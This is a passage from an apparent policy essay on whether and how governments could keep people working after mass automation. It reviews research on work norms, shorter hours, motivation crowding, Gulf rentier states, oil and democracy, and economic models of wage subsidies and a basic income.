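*Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) followed British people over seven years. Unemployed people had better mental health when more people in their region, or their own partner, were also out of work, and the pattern was stronger for men. People whose well-being fell most when they lost their job were also less likely to stay unemployed. These findings suggest that the norm of working can weaken as more people lose their jobs. Unemployment then hurts less, so people have less reason to search, and still more of them remain out of work. After mass automation, the norm might therefore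 weaken even if the government did not intend it.

### Correcting beliefs in Saudi Arabia

While the Swiss and British studies observed existing norms, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, changed what people believed about one. They gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups of about 30, and asked each man privately whether women should be free to work outside the home. About 87 per cent said yes, but roughly three quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room had agreed.

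The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure. Every man could next choose between a small gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches people with jobs. Of the men told the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. By the time of follow-up calls about four months later, 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other men's wives, and for interviews the shares were 6 and 1 per cent. Slightly more of the informed men's wives also had a job outside the home, but that difference could be due to chance.

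This is the clearest case of a deliberate change to a work norm, because the researchers assigned the information at random and measured what people did. Most of the men already supported women's work, so they had little need to change their own opinions. They learned that other men would not disapprove. It is harder to say whether the women's motivation changed, because many of the wives who applied may have wanted a job all along and needed their husband's agreement. But a second experiment studied women applying for temporary survey work, and those who heard how much support there was were more likely to switch from a job at home to a better-paid one outside it. This suggests that fear of disapproval had been limiting some women's own choices too.

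*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* found that male and female students at a Riyadh university also underestimated support for women working. Their answers about the effects on family life followed a markedly different pattern, so a correction that works for one belief may not work for a related one.

The method is cheap and, unlike Saudi Arabia's hiring quotas, requires nothing of employers. A Saudi state fund for workforce development helped pay for the research, according to The National. But the method can weaken a norm only where most people privately disagree with it. If a survey showed that most people did look down on those without jobs, publishing the result could make the stigma worse. Nobody knows what most people would privately think of joblessness after mass automation.

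### How much work is enough?

A government could also spread the remaining work more widely by shortening the working week. This would make sense if a small job brought most of the benefits of a large one. *A shorter working week for everyone* (Kamerāde and colleagues, 2019) tested this by following more than 70,000 people in Britain between 2009 and 2018. When people without a job started working up to eight hours a week, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30 per cent on average. Working longer brought no clear further gain. To become more satisfied with their lives, men also needed only about eight hours of work a week, but women needed around 20.

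Kamerāde and colleagues controlled for differences in personality by following the same people over time, and they also adjusted for household income. But some people may have taken a job after their health had already begun to improve. People who work one day a week are also unusual in today's Britain. Many probably have a partner's earnings, a pension or a course to attend, so a short job may suit them better than it would suit someone who wanted full-time work.

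The experiment in the Rohingya camps, where the job also took only the equivalent of about one working day a week, makes it more likely that the short job itself helped in Britain too. Neither study can show whether an eight-hour week would still give people status if everyone worked one.

People who already have full-time jobs also seem to benefit from shorter hours. Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being*, studied 2,896 employees of 141 organisations in six English-speaking countries. The organisations spent about two months cutting meetings and other low-value tasks, then tried a four-day week on full pay for six months. The average working week fell by about five hours. Compared with 285 employees of 12 firms that kept their usual hours, those in the trial had less burnout, better mental and physical health and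 higher job satisfaction. The benefits were largest for people whose hours fell most.

All the organisations had volunteered, so they were probably ones where a shorter week was easy to arrange and managers wanted it to succeed. Employees knew the shorter week might become permanent if the trial went well, which gave them a reason to report good results. Six months is also too short to tell whether the pleasure of an extra day off fades.

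Studies of national laws include firms that did not volunteer to cut hours, and their results are less consistent. Lepinteur (2019) found that compulsory cuts in hours in Portugal and France made affected workers more satisfied with their jobs and their leisure. Rudolf (2014) found that South Korea's move from a six-day to a five-day week did not increase satisfaction with work or life, possibly because people had to do the same work in less time. A shorter week may therefore help only if employers also reduce the workload.

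Each of these policies reduced hours by design, and none of the studies measured whether people became keener to work. Some plausibly would, since some of the workers in Jacobs's survey who would quit a five-day job might keep a two-day one.

### When pay or pressure weakens interest

Paying people to do something they already enjoy can reduce their interest in it, an effect called motivation crowding. In one experiment, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) chose 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing. They promised some of them a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, the teachers put the drawing materials out again with no reward on offer. The children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 17 to 18 per cent in the other two groups. One explanation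 is that the first group had come to see drawing as something they did for a prize.

The effect of rewards on interest depends on the kind of reward and the task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 experiments and found no loss of interest when the reward was unexpected, when people got it whether or not they did the task, or when the task was dull. Praise tended to increase interest. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), who are more sceptical that rewards crowd out motivation, found that rewards could make people more interested in dull tasks. Most of these experiments involved students or children doing a puzzle or game for less than an hour, so they are only a rough guide to how decades of wages affect adults.

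A basic income should not crowd out people's interest in an activity, because they receive the money whatever they do. The Irish artists spent more time on their art, which fits this prediction. Wages are more likely to weaken interest among the third of workers in Jacobs's survey who value the work itself most. When paid work ends, these workers might, like the children, find the activity less appealing without the reward, although their interest might return with time. People in dull jobs had little interest in the work to begin with, so wages could not have weakened it much.

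Threats and close supervision can have a similar effect, so governments have reason to be careful with compulsion. Compulsion might be one reason Germany's One-Euro-Jobs did less for well-being than the voluntary pilot that followed, though the two programmes differed in other ways.

### Should a state shape what people want?

One argument for encouraging work is that people may misjudge what is good for them, for example by overlooking the latent benefits of a job when deciding whether to quit. Economists call such an overlooked benefit or cost an internality. Another argument is that working affects other people. When someone leaves a workplace, their colleagues lose some company, and a town where few people have anything to do together may become less stable. These effects are externalities, and even a well-informed person has little reason to consider them when deciding whether to work.

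Supporters can also argue that governments influence what people want whether they mean to or not. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, argue that whoever designs a system of choices has to pick some starting point, and that people will tend to follow it. Germany's pension system, for example, has to set some retirement age. This is a good argument for choosing the age carefully, but a weaker one for a campaign to make people love work, since a government can easily do without one.

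The classic objection comes from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that people usually know their own interests better than officials do, and that a society learns how to live well by letting people try different ways of life. Evidence on retirement partly supports this objection. Americans who left work when they became eligible for a pension gained a sense of purpose on average, so a government that assumed everyone needs a job would have been wrong about many of them.

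Philosophers also disagree about whether people who could work owe it to others to do so. Rawls (1988) wrote that those who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and have no claim on public funds. Van Parijs (1991), in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed*, replied that jobs are a scarce and valuable resource. People who give up their share of jobs leave more for others, and a state that does not favour one way of life over another should compensate them with an unconditional income. Mass automation would weaken Rawls's argument. Supporting the surfer seems unfair because other people have to work to feed him, which would no longer be true if machines did most of the work. The case for promoting work would then have to rest on internalities and externalities, which are hard to measure.

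Whether changing a norm is defensible also depends on the method. The Saudi researchers corrected a mistaken belief among men and left them free to ignore the correction. The change also gave women more choice. A stronger duty to work, like that in some Swiss communities, operates partly by making unemployed people miserable. That may be defensible when they can find jobs, but when there are too few jobs, it makes people suffer for something they cannot change.

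A government might instead try to persuade people to be happy without work, which could be cheaper than providing jobs. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), describes how people stop wanting what they cannot have. Such contentment is hard to distinguish from the resignation that the researchers saw in most Marienthal families. A reasonable test is whether people would still accept the change in their wishes after learning how and why the government had brought it about. Publishing accurate surveys of what neighbours think would probably pass this test, while a campaign that depended on people not noticing it would fail.

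## What happened where oil income reduced the need to work?

In the Gulf states, citizens still had jobs despite the oil income, but mostly in government, while migrants did most of the private-sector work. Some governments have since tried to move citizens into private-sector jobs. Saudi Arabia has gone furthest, and the share of its women in the labour force has roughly doubled since 2016. Since about 1980, countries with a lot of oil have also been less likely to become democracies, though researchers dispute how much of this is due to the oil.

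A rentier state gets most of its income from natural resources and little from taxing its people's work. It is the closest existing case of a nation whose income does not depend on its citizens' labour. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) lists three main features of such a state: the money comes from abroad, only a few people help to produce it, and the government receives most of it. In the Arab oil states of the time, no more than 2 to 3 per cent of workers produced and distributed the oil, which made up 60 to 80 per cent of the economy.

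The comparison with mass automation is limited because the oil industry, though it employs few people, does not replace workers in other jobs. The Gulf states still needed people to teach classes and build houses, and they brought in migrants for this work. In Kuwait, about 3.04 million people had jobs in June 2026, and only one in seven was Kuwaiti, according to official figures reported in the newspaper *Al-Anba* (Ibrahim, 2026). Citizens could leave most private-sector work to migrants, as people might one day leave it to machines, but employers still had work for any citizen who wanted it.

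Beblawi argues that oil money creates a "rentier mentality", in which people see income as a result of luck or position rather than work. In Kuwait, the government gave each citizen the right to buy shares in new companies, and people who did not want the shares sold that right to others. Foreigners who wanted to practise a trade needed a citizen to sponsor them, and the sponsor took part of their earnings. These examples show that citizenship could be a source of income, but not that people wanted to work less, and Beblawi assumes the mentality without measuring it.

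### Public jobs for citizens

Gulf rulers shared oil money with their citizens. In the early 1950s Kuwait's ruler bought land from prominent families at far above its market value, and governments later provided free or very cheap health care and education. They also gave jobs to most citizens who wanted one. This policy resembles a job guarantee, but it covered graduates as well as the long-term unemployed, and the jobs often paid better than private work. Beblawi writes that civil servants usually saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours.

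Kuwait has largely kept the system. About 80 per cent of working citizens had government jobs in June 2026, a share that has barely changed, according to the Global Payroll Association's *Public-private employment divide persists*. In Qatar the share is at least as high if state-owned companies are included. Most working Emiratis also have public jobs, but the United Arab Emirates now requires private firms with 50 or more staff to raise the share of Emiratis in skilled jobs every year. More than 150,000 Emiratis worked in the private sector by mid-2025. Saudi Arabia has far more citizens to employ and less oil money per citizen. About 2.4 million Saudis had private jobs in 2025.

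Another 2026 article in *Al-Anba* reported that 431,000 Kuwaiti citizens had jobs and about 523,000 were outside the labour force. About 186,000 of those outside it were retired, and others were looking after a home. Women's labour force participation is also low in several Arab countries with little oil, so these figures cannot show how many Kuwaitis would work if the country were poorer.

A preference for government jobs also doesn't show that people dislike work. Suppose a graduate would accept 800 dinars a month if no public job were available, but expects to get one paying 1,400 within a year. The graduate may turn down a private job at 1,000 because the prospect of the public job raises their reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept, for private work.

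The IMF (2026) therefore advises Kuwait to reduce the extra pay in the public sector. Private pay may already be catching up. By June 2026, citizens' average private-sector salary had risen 29.1 per cent, to 1,433 dinars a month (about $4,700), according to Arab Times' *Kuwait private-sector salaries for Kuwaiti citizens jump 29.1%* (2026). But an average can also rise because low-paid people leave, and the share of citizens in public jobs has not yet fallen.

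### Saudi Arabia's hiring quotas

In 2010 Saudis made up only 10 per cent of private-sector workers outside the oil industry, according to the American Economic Association's *Hiring at home* (2017). Many Saudis wanted jobs but could not get them. Unemployment at the time was 33 per cent among young adults and among women, according to Cortés in *The Costs of Using Quotas to Nationalize the Labor Force*.

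In 2011 the government introduced Nitaqat, a quota system that sorted private firms into colour bands by the share of their workers who were Saudi. The thresholds varied by industry and firm size. Firms in the green and platinum bands got benefits such as faster visas, while firms below their quota faced limits on hiring foreigners.

A firm can meet such a quota by hiring citizens or by employing fewer foreigners. A firm with 100 workers, four of them Saudi, could meet a 6 per cent quota by hiring three more Saudis, which would bring it to seven out of 103. It could also meet the quota by dismissing 34 foreigners and hiring no one, which would leave four Saudis out of 66.

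*Can Hiring Quotas Work?* (Peck, 2017) used government records on individual firms to compare those below their quota with those above it. A firm just below its quota gains much more from hiring another Saudi than a firm that has already met it. If firms below the quota hire more Saudis than those above it, the quota is a more likely cause than general economic growth. The paper found that the programme raised Saudi employment but substantially harmed firms. More of them closed, and those that survived employed fewer people in total. Most of the harm fell on firms that had started with no Saudi workers.

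The records list who was on a firm's payroll, but not how much those people did or whether they wanted the job. The quota also worked by making it harder to hire foreigners, so it was effective only because firms wanted foreign workers. A firm that needed hardly any workers could ignore it with little consequence.

### What brought Saudi women into work

The quotas did not mention women, but women gained a great deal from them. The number of Saudi women working in the private sector rose from about 56,000 in 2010 to 606,000 by the end of 2017. *Big Push Policies and Firm-Level Barriers to Employing Women* attributes much of the early growth to firms that had previously employed only men. Saudi rules required separate offices and facilities for women, so the first woman a firm hired was very expensive. If the facilities cost 100,000 riyals, for example, a firm that hired twenty women would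 spend only 5,000 per woman. Once a firm needed more Saudis to meet its quota, it could be worth building the facilities and hiring many women.

Firms behaved as this explanation predicts. In a 2019 lecture, Peck reported that some all-male firms had hired many women at once, and that firms that had begun to employ women went on to hire more. The King Faisal Center for Research and Islamic Studies summarised the lecture in *Participating More*.

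The share of all Saudi women who were working or looking for work rose from less than a fifth in 2016 to more than a third by 2024. Several things changed during those years, and no study has separated their effects:

| Possible cause | What changed | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Hiring quotas from 2011; women could drive from 2018 and travel without a guardian's permission from 2019 | Strong for the quotas, weaker for the later reforms |
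| Norms | Men learned that other men supported women's work | An experiment found more job applications, but no clear rise in employment |
| Fiscal pressure | Oil prices fell sharply from 2014; a sales tax began at 5 per cent in 2018 and rose to 15 per cent in 2020 | Plausible, but untested |
| Pay | From 2021 a Saudi counted fully towards the quota only at 4,000 riyals a month or more | Came after much of the rise |

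The evidence is strongest for the rules, at least for the years before 2018. Many women were already looking for work without success before the reforms, and most of the men in the Riyadh experiment privately approved of women working. Much of the rise in participation therefore probably came from removing obstacles rather than from increasing women's desire to work.

If fiscal pressure led families to seek a second income, through higher prices and less generous public spending, then part of the rise came from a renewed need for money. That part would be a poor guide to what a government could achieve after mass automation, when people might have enough to live on without a job.

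### Whether oil weakens democracy

Beblawi argues that people who pay virtually no tax demand less say in how their country is run. A government funded by oil has less reason to bargain with its citizens, because it does not need to tax their earnings. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for most of the time since independence, which is unusual in the Gulf. But the emir suspended it in May 2024, according to BTI's *Kuwait* (2026), an assessment of the country's political system.

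*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested the general claim with data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the scores with fuel exports as a share of the economy, adjusting for income, religion, the country's own score five years earlier and other factors. Relying on oil as heavily as Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. Ross notes that farming employs many more people and brings the state less money, which fits the idea that a government's need for its people's work matters to democracy.

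Ross considers three ways in which oil could protect an authoritarian government. The government can use oil income to keep taxes low and spend generously, which reduces demands for change. It can also use the income to pay for stronger security forces. Finally, oil can allow the economy to grow without the social changes, such as more education and specialised work, that often help people to organise.

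Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, reached the opposite conclusion, mainly because they compared countries differently. Suppose that every year a country with oil scores 2 and a country without oil scores 8. Comparing the two would make oil appear to lower the score by six points, but the gap could come from another lasting difference, such as their histories. Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time to see whether its score fell as its oil income rose. In this example they would find no effect, because neither country's score changes. This method prevents researchers from mistaking a country's history for the effect of oil, but makes it hard to detect an effect that is always present.

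Using data going back to 1800, they found that only eight of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals tended to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Nineteen tended to become more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Ross himself reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when the analysis used only changes within countries.

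Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied to Haber and Menaldo using the same data. They pointed out that no country produced much oil before 1918, and that foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s. Governments then took over the industry, and their share of the profits rose from about 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. If oil protects rulers by giving them money, it should have had little effect before these takeovers. The table shows the chance that a country became a democracy in a given year.

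| Period | Countries with little or no oil | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, a country with little or no oil would have about a 53 per cent chance of becoming a democracy within 20 years, compared with about 27 per cent for an oil producer. Andersen and Ross also argue that Haber and Menaldo lacked a proper control group. Oil states became slightly more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries changed much more, and we can't see that difference by looking at the oil states alone.

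This convincingly explains why the two earlier studies disagreed, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the effect begins after 1980, and by 4.7 points if it begins after 1984. Andersen and Ross also say they cannot prove that government control of the oil caused the change.

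Countries where oil production has declined provide another test of the theory. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about nine points out of 100 relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell and protests for democracy became more common, as the theory predicts. But compared with countries that had no oil, the oil states that peaked after 1980 had only stopped falling behind and were not catching up.

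Other researchers doubt that oil has a general effect on democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy and civil rights. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that a particular set of events in the Middle East and North Africa makes the pattern look worldwide. Together, the studies suggest that oil money has probably helped some authoritarian governments survive since the 1970s, but not that it makes every country less democratic.

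The timing is also informative because oil production needed few workers both before and after governments took control of it. The main change was who received the money. If Andersen and Ross are right, the political danger comes less from an industry that employs few people than from a government that doesn't depend on its people for revenue.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway was already a stable democracy with an effective tax system when companies found oil there in 1969. Fuel exports made up about 13 per cent of its economy in 1995, but Ross notes that large oil discoveries seem to have done no harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti compared 12 countries with weighted mixes of similar countries that had not had an oil shock. In most cases democracy suffered in the long run, but not in countries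 that had been highly democratic beforehand.

A study of Brazilian towns helps explain why existing institutions matter. Brazil distributes offshore oil money by rules that make some towns richer than others almost at random. In *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026) found that this money helped sitting politicians win re-election where institutions were weak. They suggest that politicians there can use it to buy support.

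Norway also managed its oil income in a way that kept its citizens' work important. The government puts the income into a fund that invests abroad, and aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund's value each year. It does not pay the money out to citizens, who still need jobs and pay high taxes on their wages. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can survive large oil revenues, but it offers little evidence about what happens when people no longer need to work.

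Alaska pays its residents directly, through a yearly dividend from its oil fund. The dividend is too small to live on and had little effect on employment, but it gave residents a reason to protect the fund. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it should spend part of the fund's earnings on public services, and about 83 per cent said no. Alaska had also abolished its income tax in 1980, so residents had become used to receiving money from the state without paying income tax.

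Public support did not protect the dividend when oil revenue fell. The usual formula would have given $2,052 in 2016, but the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend to $1,022. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that lawmakers could set the amount each year regardless of the formula. Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, won the 2018 election after promising to restore the full dividend, but the legislature refused to fund it. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000.

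Alaskans could vote before the oil money arrived, which gave them some power over these decisions. The legislature still had to choose between the dividend, public services and new taxes, and many voters wanted the services too. Alaska's experience suggests that direct payments give people a shared interest in defending them, but a payment formula set by ordinary law is weak protection when money is short. It cannot show whether such payments would be any safer under a government that did not face elections.

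## Which policy levers would remain if AI removed economic need?

Governments could still pay people to work after mass automation, but this would become expensive because an extra dollar means little to someone who already has plenty. Two other levers would remain more effective. A government could make part of everyone's income depend on some contribution, which would restore a little of the economic need to work, or it could make the work itself more worthwhile. The economics of the first lever is fairly clear, but there is much less evidence on whether people would value work that machines do better, or need work at all.

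### When a person with enough money still works

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, model a person who divides their time between work and leisure. Three amounts matter: *w*, what the person would earn by working all the time; *T*, their income from other sources, such as a basic income; and *c0*, the least they can survive on. If *w* and *T* together are less than *c0*, the person cannot survive however hard they work. If only *T* is less than *c0*, they work because they have to. Once *T* exceeds *c0* they have a choice, and they work only if

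*w* > *v′*(1) / *u′*(*T* − *c0*)

The fraction is their reservation wage. The numerator is how much they would miss the first bit of free time they gave up, and the denominator is how much they value one more dollar when they already have *T*. As *T* rises, an extra dollar matters less to them, so their reservation wage rises.

Korinek and Juelfs then allow for people who enjoy their work. As an illustration, suppose that a person's well-being is

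ln(*c* − *c0*) + ln(1 − *l*) + *a* × *l*

where *c* is what they spend, *l* is the share of their time they work and *a* is the amenity of the work, or how much they enjoy it. This person works only if *w* is above (1 − *a*)(*T* − *c0*). Measure money in thousands of dollars a year, and let *c0* be 10, *w* be 2 and *a* be 0.5. If *T* is 30, the person needs a wage above 10 to do any work, so a wage subsidy must exceed 8. If *T* is 110, they need a wage above 50, so the subsidy must exceed 48. The table shows what the subsidy must exceed for jobs that the person enjoys more or less.

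| Income without work (*T*) | *a* = 0 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.9 | *a* = 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 8 | 0 | No subsidy needed |
| 110 | 98 | 48 | 8 | No subsidy needed |

These are full-time rates, and they are only enough to get the person to start. To get someone with *a* = 0.5 to spend a fifth of their time at work, the government would have to pay them about $3,100 a year at the lower income and $17,200 at the higher one. A government that collected a good share of the proceeds of automation might afford this, so pay would still be useful, but improving the job would become more valuable as people got richer. Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the subsidy by 8 at the lower income and by 40 at the higher one.

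Some real workers fit the last column. About a quarter of the workers in Jacobs's survey would not quit even if they were paid their full salary to do so, so they must value the job more than the free time. In Korinek and Juelfs's model, such people should keep working however rich society becomes and however little they produce.

The example is rough but not wildly unrealistic. For someone who works a third of their time with *a* = 0.5, each extra dollar of unearned income reduces earnings by about 31 cents, within the range of 11 to 50 cents in the lottery studies. A more serious limitation is that the model takes people's tastes as given. A subsidy changes whether they work, but not how much they enjoy it. To change their motivation, a government would have to raise *a*, and the model does not include a way to do that.

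### Who would stop working first

Korinek and Juelfs also ask how an ideal planner, who counts everyone's well-being equally, would share out work. Suppose that everyone has the same income and values an hour of free time at $10. One person produces $40 worth of goods in an hour and another produces $8. The planner would have only the first person work, because the second person's free hour is worth more than the goods they would produce. If machines then made everyone so rich that they valued a free hour at $50, the planner would have neither person work.

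The planner therefore phases out work for the least productive people first. This is the opposite of American work requirements, which apply to people on low incomes. Productive people end up worse off than unproductive ones because they have the same income and less free time, so few people would want to reveal how productive they were. Korinek and Juelfs present this system as an ideal to compare real policies with, and say that it ignores incentives.

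Productivity is also a poor guide to who should stop working first if some unproductive people enjoy work a lot. The refugees in Bangladesh and the long-term unemployed in Marienthal had little prospect of ordinary paid work, yet they gained a lot from a job. When Korinek and Juelfs include the non-monetary benefits of work in their model, the planner first releases people who produce little and get little out of their work. The Americans who felt more purpose after retiring at 62 often fit that description.

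### When there is a reason to encourage work

If people judge their own interests correctly and their work affects nobody else, Korinek and Juelfs see no reason for a government to encourage it. Someone who quits after receiving a basic income has simply decided that the job was not worth the time. The case for encouragement depends on externalities, such as social ties and political stability, and on internalities, such as a daily structure that people do not realise they need. In words, their formula for the best subsidy is

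subsidy = (benefit to others + benefit the worker overlooks) ÷ value of an extra dollar to the worker

Either benefit can be negative. Commuters slow each other down, and people who work long hours for status push others down the ranking. Some people also believe that work makes them happy when they would be happier with their families. In these cases the formula implies a tax on work.

People who underrate work should not necessarily do more of it. Suppose the person in the example thinks *a* is 0.5 when it is really 0.9. With an income of 30, the best subsidy is 8, which makes them just willing to work. With an income of 110, the formula gives 40, which is not enough to get them to work. That is the right result, because someone that rich would be better off with the free time even if they knew how much they would enjoy the job.

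In a very rich society, then, encouraging work is justified only if the work greatly benefits other people, or if some people would be better off working unpaid but don't know it. Such people may exist, since most of the refugees who had done the survey job were willing to do another week unpaid. If people learn the value of a job by doing it, a short trial would be cheaper than a permanent subsidy.

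Korinek and Juelfs doubt that a society could agree on how large these effects are. They also ask whether work is the best way to produce them. For example, a government that wants neighbours to know each other could pay for meeting places instead of jobs.

### Wage subsidies and jobs reserved for people

Wage subsidies in Germany made long-term unemployed people more satisfied with their lives, but they had lacked both work and money. After mass automation, a subsidy set as a percentage of the wage would do very little, because 50 per cent of a tiny wage is still tiny. The government would instead have to pay a fixed amount per hour, in effect becoming the employer. Much of the money would also go to people who would have worked anyway. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, add that a tax on capital reduces inequality less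 if the revenue subsidises labour than if it funds a basic income.

A government could instead reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that customers want a person to do even though a machine could do it better and more cheaply. Their examples include priests and judges. Such jobs survive only if customers can tell people from machines, still prefer people and can afford to pay them. A government could require labels on machines and give customers an income. It could also ban machines from a job, but if machine judges made fewer mistakes, keeping human judges would expose defendants to more of them.

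Korinek and Juelfs also describe a hiring mandate, under which a company must employ a certain number of people for every million dollars of profit or pay a penalty. If the penalty were $50,000 per missing worker, a company would be willing to pay up to about $50,000 to someone who produced nothing. Because people accept less pay for work they enjoy, companies would have a reason to make these jobs pleasant. Saudi Arabia's quotas raised employment among citizens but had little effect on firms that needed few workers. A rule based on profits would avoid that problem, but it would not give the new employees anything useful to do, and some workers in the French job scheme were unhappy for that reason.

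Care is probably the best place to look for useful work, because many people want a human being to look after them. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes more jobs in care, education and community services, and direct support that recognises caregiving as economically valuable work. The German pilot gives some grounds for optimism, since social work was one of its main activities and nearly all participants found their jobs meaningful. But a government mainly interested in keeping people busy might send carers who did not want to be there, and the people they looked after would suffer.

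### An income that depends on contributing

A basic income conditional on contribution would give people the full payment only if they did something useful, such as public works or looking after a relative. Suppose the person in the example has an income of 110 and will lose part of it unless they work a tenth of their time. They would work to avoid losing about 5, or about 0.9 if their income were 30. The penalty has to grow as people get richer, but the government would be deducting it from a payment that also grows. A bonus of similar size would motivate people about as well, but the government would have to pay it to everyone who complied, while a penalty would cost nothing in payments if everyone complied.

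Attaching a condition to payments is therefore the cheapest lever for raising participation, but it also has the worst record in recent practice. In Arkansas, many people wrongly lost their insurance under the Medicaid work requirement. Such mistakes could be more serious after mass automation, since people could not make up for a lost payment by finding a job. A government could limit the damage by making only a small part of the income conditional.

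Officials would also have to decide what counts as a contribution. A narrow list would leave out people who write music or look after friends, but a list that included everything would change nobody's behaviour. Korinek and Juelfs therefore prefer an unconditional income, which people could still combine with work they enjoyed.

Civic service would avoid some of these problems by offering organised work, such as helping in schools, for a fixed period. The older volunteers in Baltimore became more eager to help the next generation. But they had applied to take part, and a compulsory programme would include many people who had not. Service would also lose much of its purpose if machines were better than volunteers at teaching children to read.

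Among the 2026 proposals from AI companies, Anthropic's $150 million national fellowship is the closest to civic service. According to WBOC, a local news outlet, the company says the fellowship will help people early in their careers to "extend the benefits of AI to communities across America". If each place cost $75,000, the money would pay for 2,000 people for one year. That might be enough to test the idea, but it is far too few to replace jobs on a large scale.

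### Shorter hours shared among more people

Sharing work by shortening everyone's hours conflicts with Korinek and Juelfs's basic result, in which the most productive people do most of the remaining work. Work sharing makes more sense if people get most of the benefit of a job from the first few hours. British data suggest this is true for mental health, for which about eight hours of work a week seemed to be enough.

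OpenAI proposes a first step in this direction. NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains* reports that the company wants governments to encourage trials of a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. Employers would keep output and service levels the same, and could turn the time saved into a permanently shorter week or paid time off. Going from 40 hours to 32 is a cut of one fifth, and seven successive cuts of one fifth would bring the week down to about eight hours.

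But employers agree to such trials because they still need their staff. If machines produced everything, a company could maintain its output without staff and would have no business reason to pay anyone for eight hours. The government would then have to require the hours or pay for them, which would have the same problems as hiring mandates and subsidies. Nobody knows whether a one-day job would still carry any status if everyone had one.

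### Education and public support for leisure

Education might make people want to do more by giving them skills they enjoy using. Stevenson's *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* describes a partial precedent. When American farms needed fewer workers in the early twentieth century, young people went to school in greater numbers than in comparable countries. Stevenson argues that this improved well-being as well as wages, because it gave teenagers protected time to grow up and new ways to gain status. But those students could expect better jobs afterwards. People given $1,000 a month in Illinois and Texas spent hardly any more time on self-improvement, so free courses might mostly attract people who already liked to study.

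Governments already influence how people spend their free time. *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (Susskind, 2023) gives the example of Britain's culture department, which encourages children to swim and cycle and supports free entry to museums. After mass automation, a government could spend much more on clubs, sports, workshops and theatres.

Data from Japan offer some support for this. In 2024 the government began asking people to rate their *ikigai*, a Japanese word for what makes life worth living, from 0 to 10. Stevenson reports that people with high scores volunteered and took part in their communities more often, and that income was only weakly related to *ikigai*. But people who already feel that life is worthwhile may be more likely to volunteer, so providing more opportunities might not raise the scores of those who don't.

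Making facilities cheap does not always get people to use them. In Marienthal, people borrowed fewer library books even when loans were free. In the United States, average time with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, and most of the drop came before the pandemic. Governments would probably support leisure better by paying people to organise regular activities and notice when someone stops coming, as a colleague or manager might.

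### The case for leaving work behind

The philosopher Danaher thinks governments should not try to save work at all. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) accepts that many people are happy in their jobs but argues that the system they work in is bad and getting worse, because employers have too much power over workers, jobs are insecure, rewards are unequal, and people spend much of their free time making themselves employable. In his view, each person has good reason to take a job, but the result of everyone doing so is bad for most of them.

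Much of this argument depends on people needing the money. An employer has far less power over someone who can leave without losing their home. Korinek and Juelfs argue that while employers still need people, an unconditional income allows workers to demand higher pay and more enjoyable jobs. Work might therefore become much better once nobody had to do it. Danaher's case would then depend on a second claim, that people would find something better to do with their time.

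Danaher himself sees a problem with that claim. Machines capable of ending paid work would probably also do better than people at science and at relieving suffering, so people could not simply leave a dull office job and devote themselves to curing diseases. He considers using technology to enhance people so they could keep up, but thinks this is uncertain and might draw them back into work.

Danaher's answer is a life centred on games, with plenty of time for friends and family. He builds on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. In golf, for example, players could carry the ball to the hole, but they agree to use clubs because they want the difficulty. Danaher adds that a game serves no larger purpose, but the skills, friendships and frustrations in it are real, and players can improve at something for its own sake without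 having to sell the result.

People still love chess decades after computers overtook the best players, which supports his view, since a better machine does not spoil a game people play for its own sake. The evidence from the Rohingya camps points the other way, because workers there seemed to care a great deal about feeling valuable to their families. If people mainly want others to need them, games will replace only part of what they get from work. That desire may be weaker in a society where nobody has to provide for a family, but no study has tested this.

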